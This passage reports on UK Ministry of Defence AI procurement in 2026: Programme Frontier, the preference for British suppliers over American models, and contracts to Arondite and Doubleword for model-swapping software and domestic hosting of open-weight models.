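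A UK government directive of March 2026 told departments to favor British suppliers of AI, and since April the Ministry of Defence has had a three-month fast lane for software, compared with an earlier average of 6.5 years (CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*). The ministry's *Programme Frontier*, announced in July, is a plan to spend about £100 million on frontier AI, starting with about £8 million for cyber defense. Bids that rely on services controlled abroad may score lower. But the ministry also wants products that are ready within months, and says it is "not looking for proposals to develop new capabilities". These preferences conflict because the most capable models for cyber defense are American. In August the ministry was still asking companies for information, according to Defence Online's *Programme FRONTIER* (2026).

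The UK Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the tools produce, according to Thomas (2026), *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*.

On 2 December 2026 the British government awarded Arondite, a British company, £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces swap AI models without replacing the systems underneath. Doubleword received £2 million to run open-weight models on British infrastructure for the government (Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026)). If Washington cut off American models again, software like Arondite's would make it easier for British forces to switch to other models, but those would probably be less capable.
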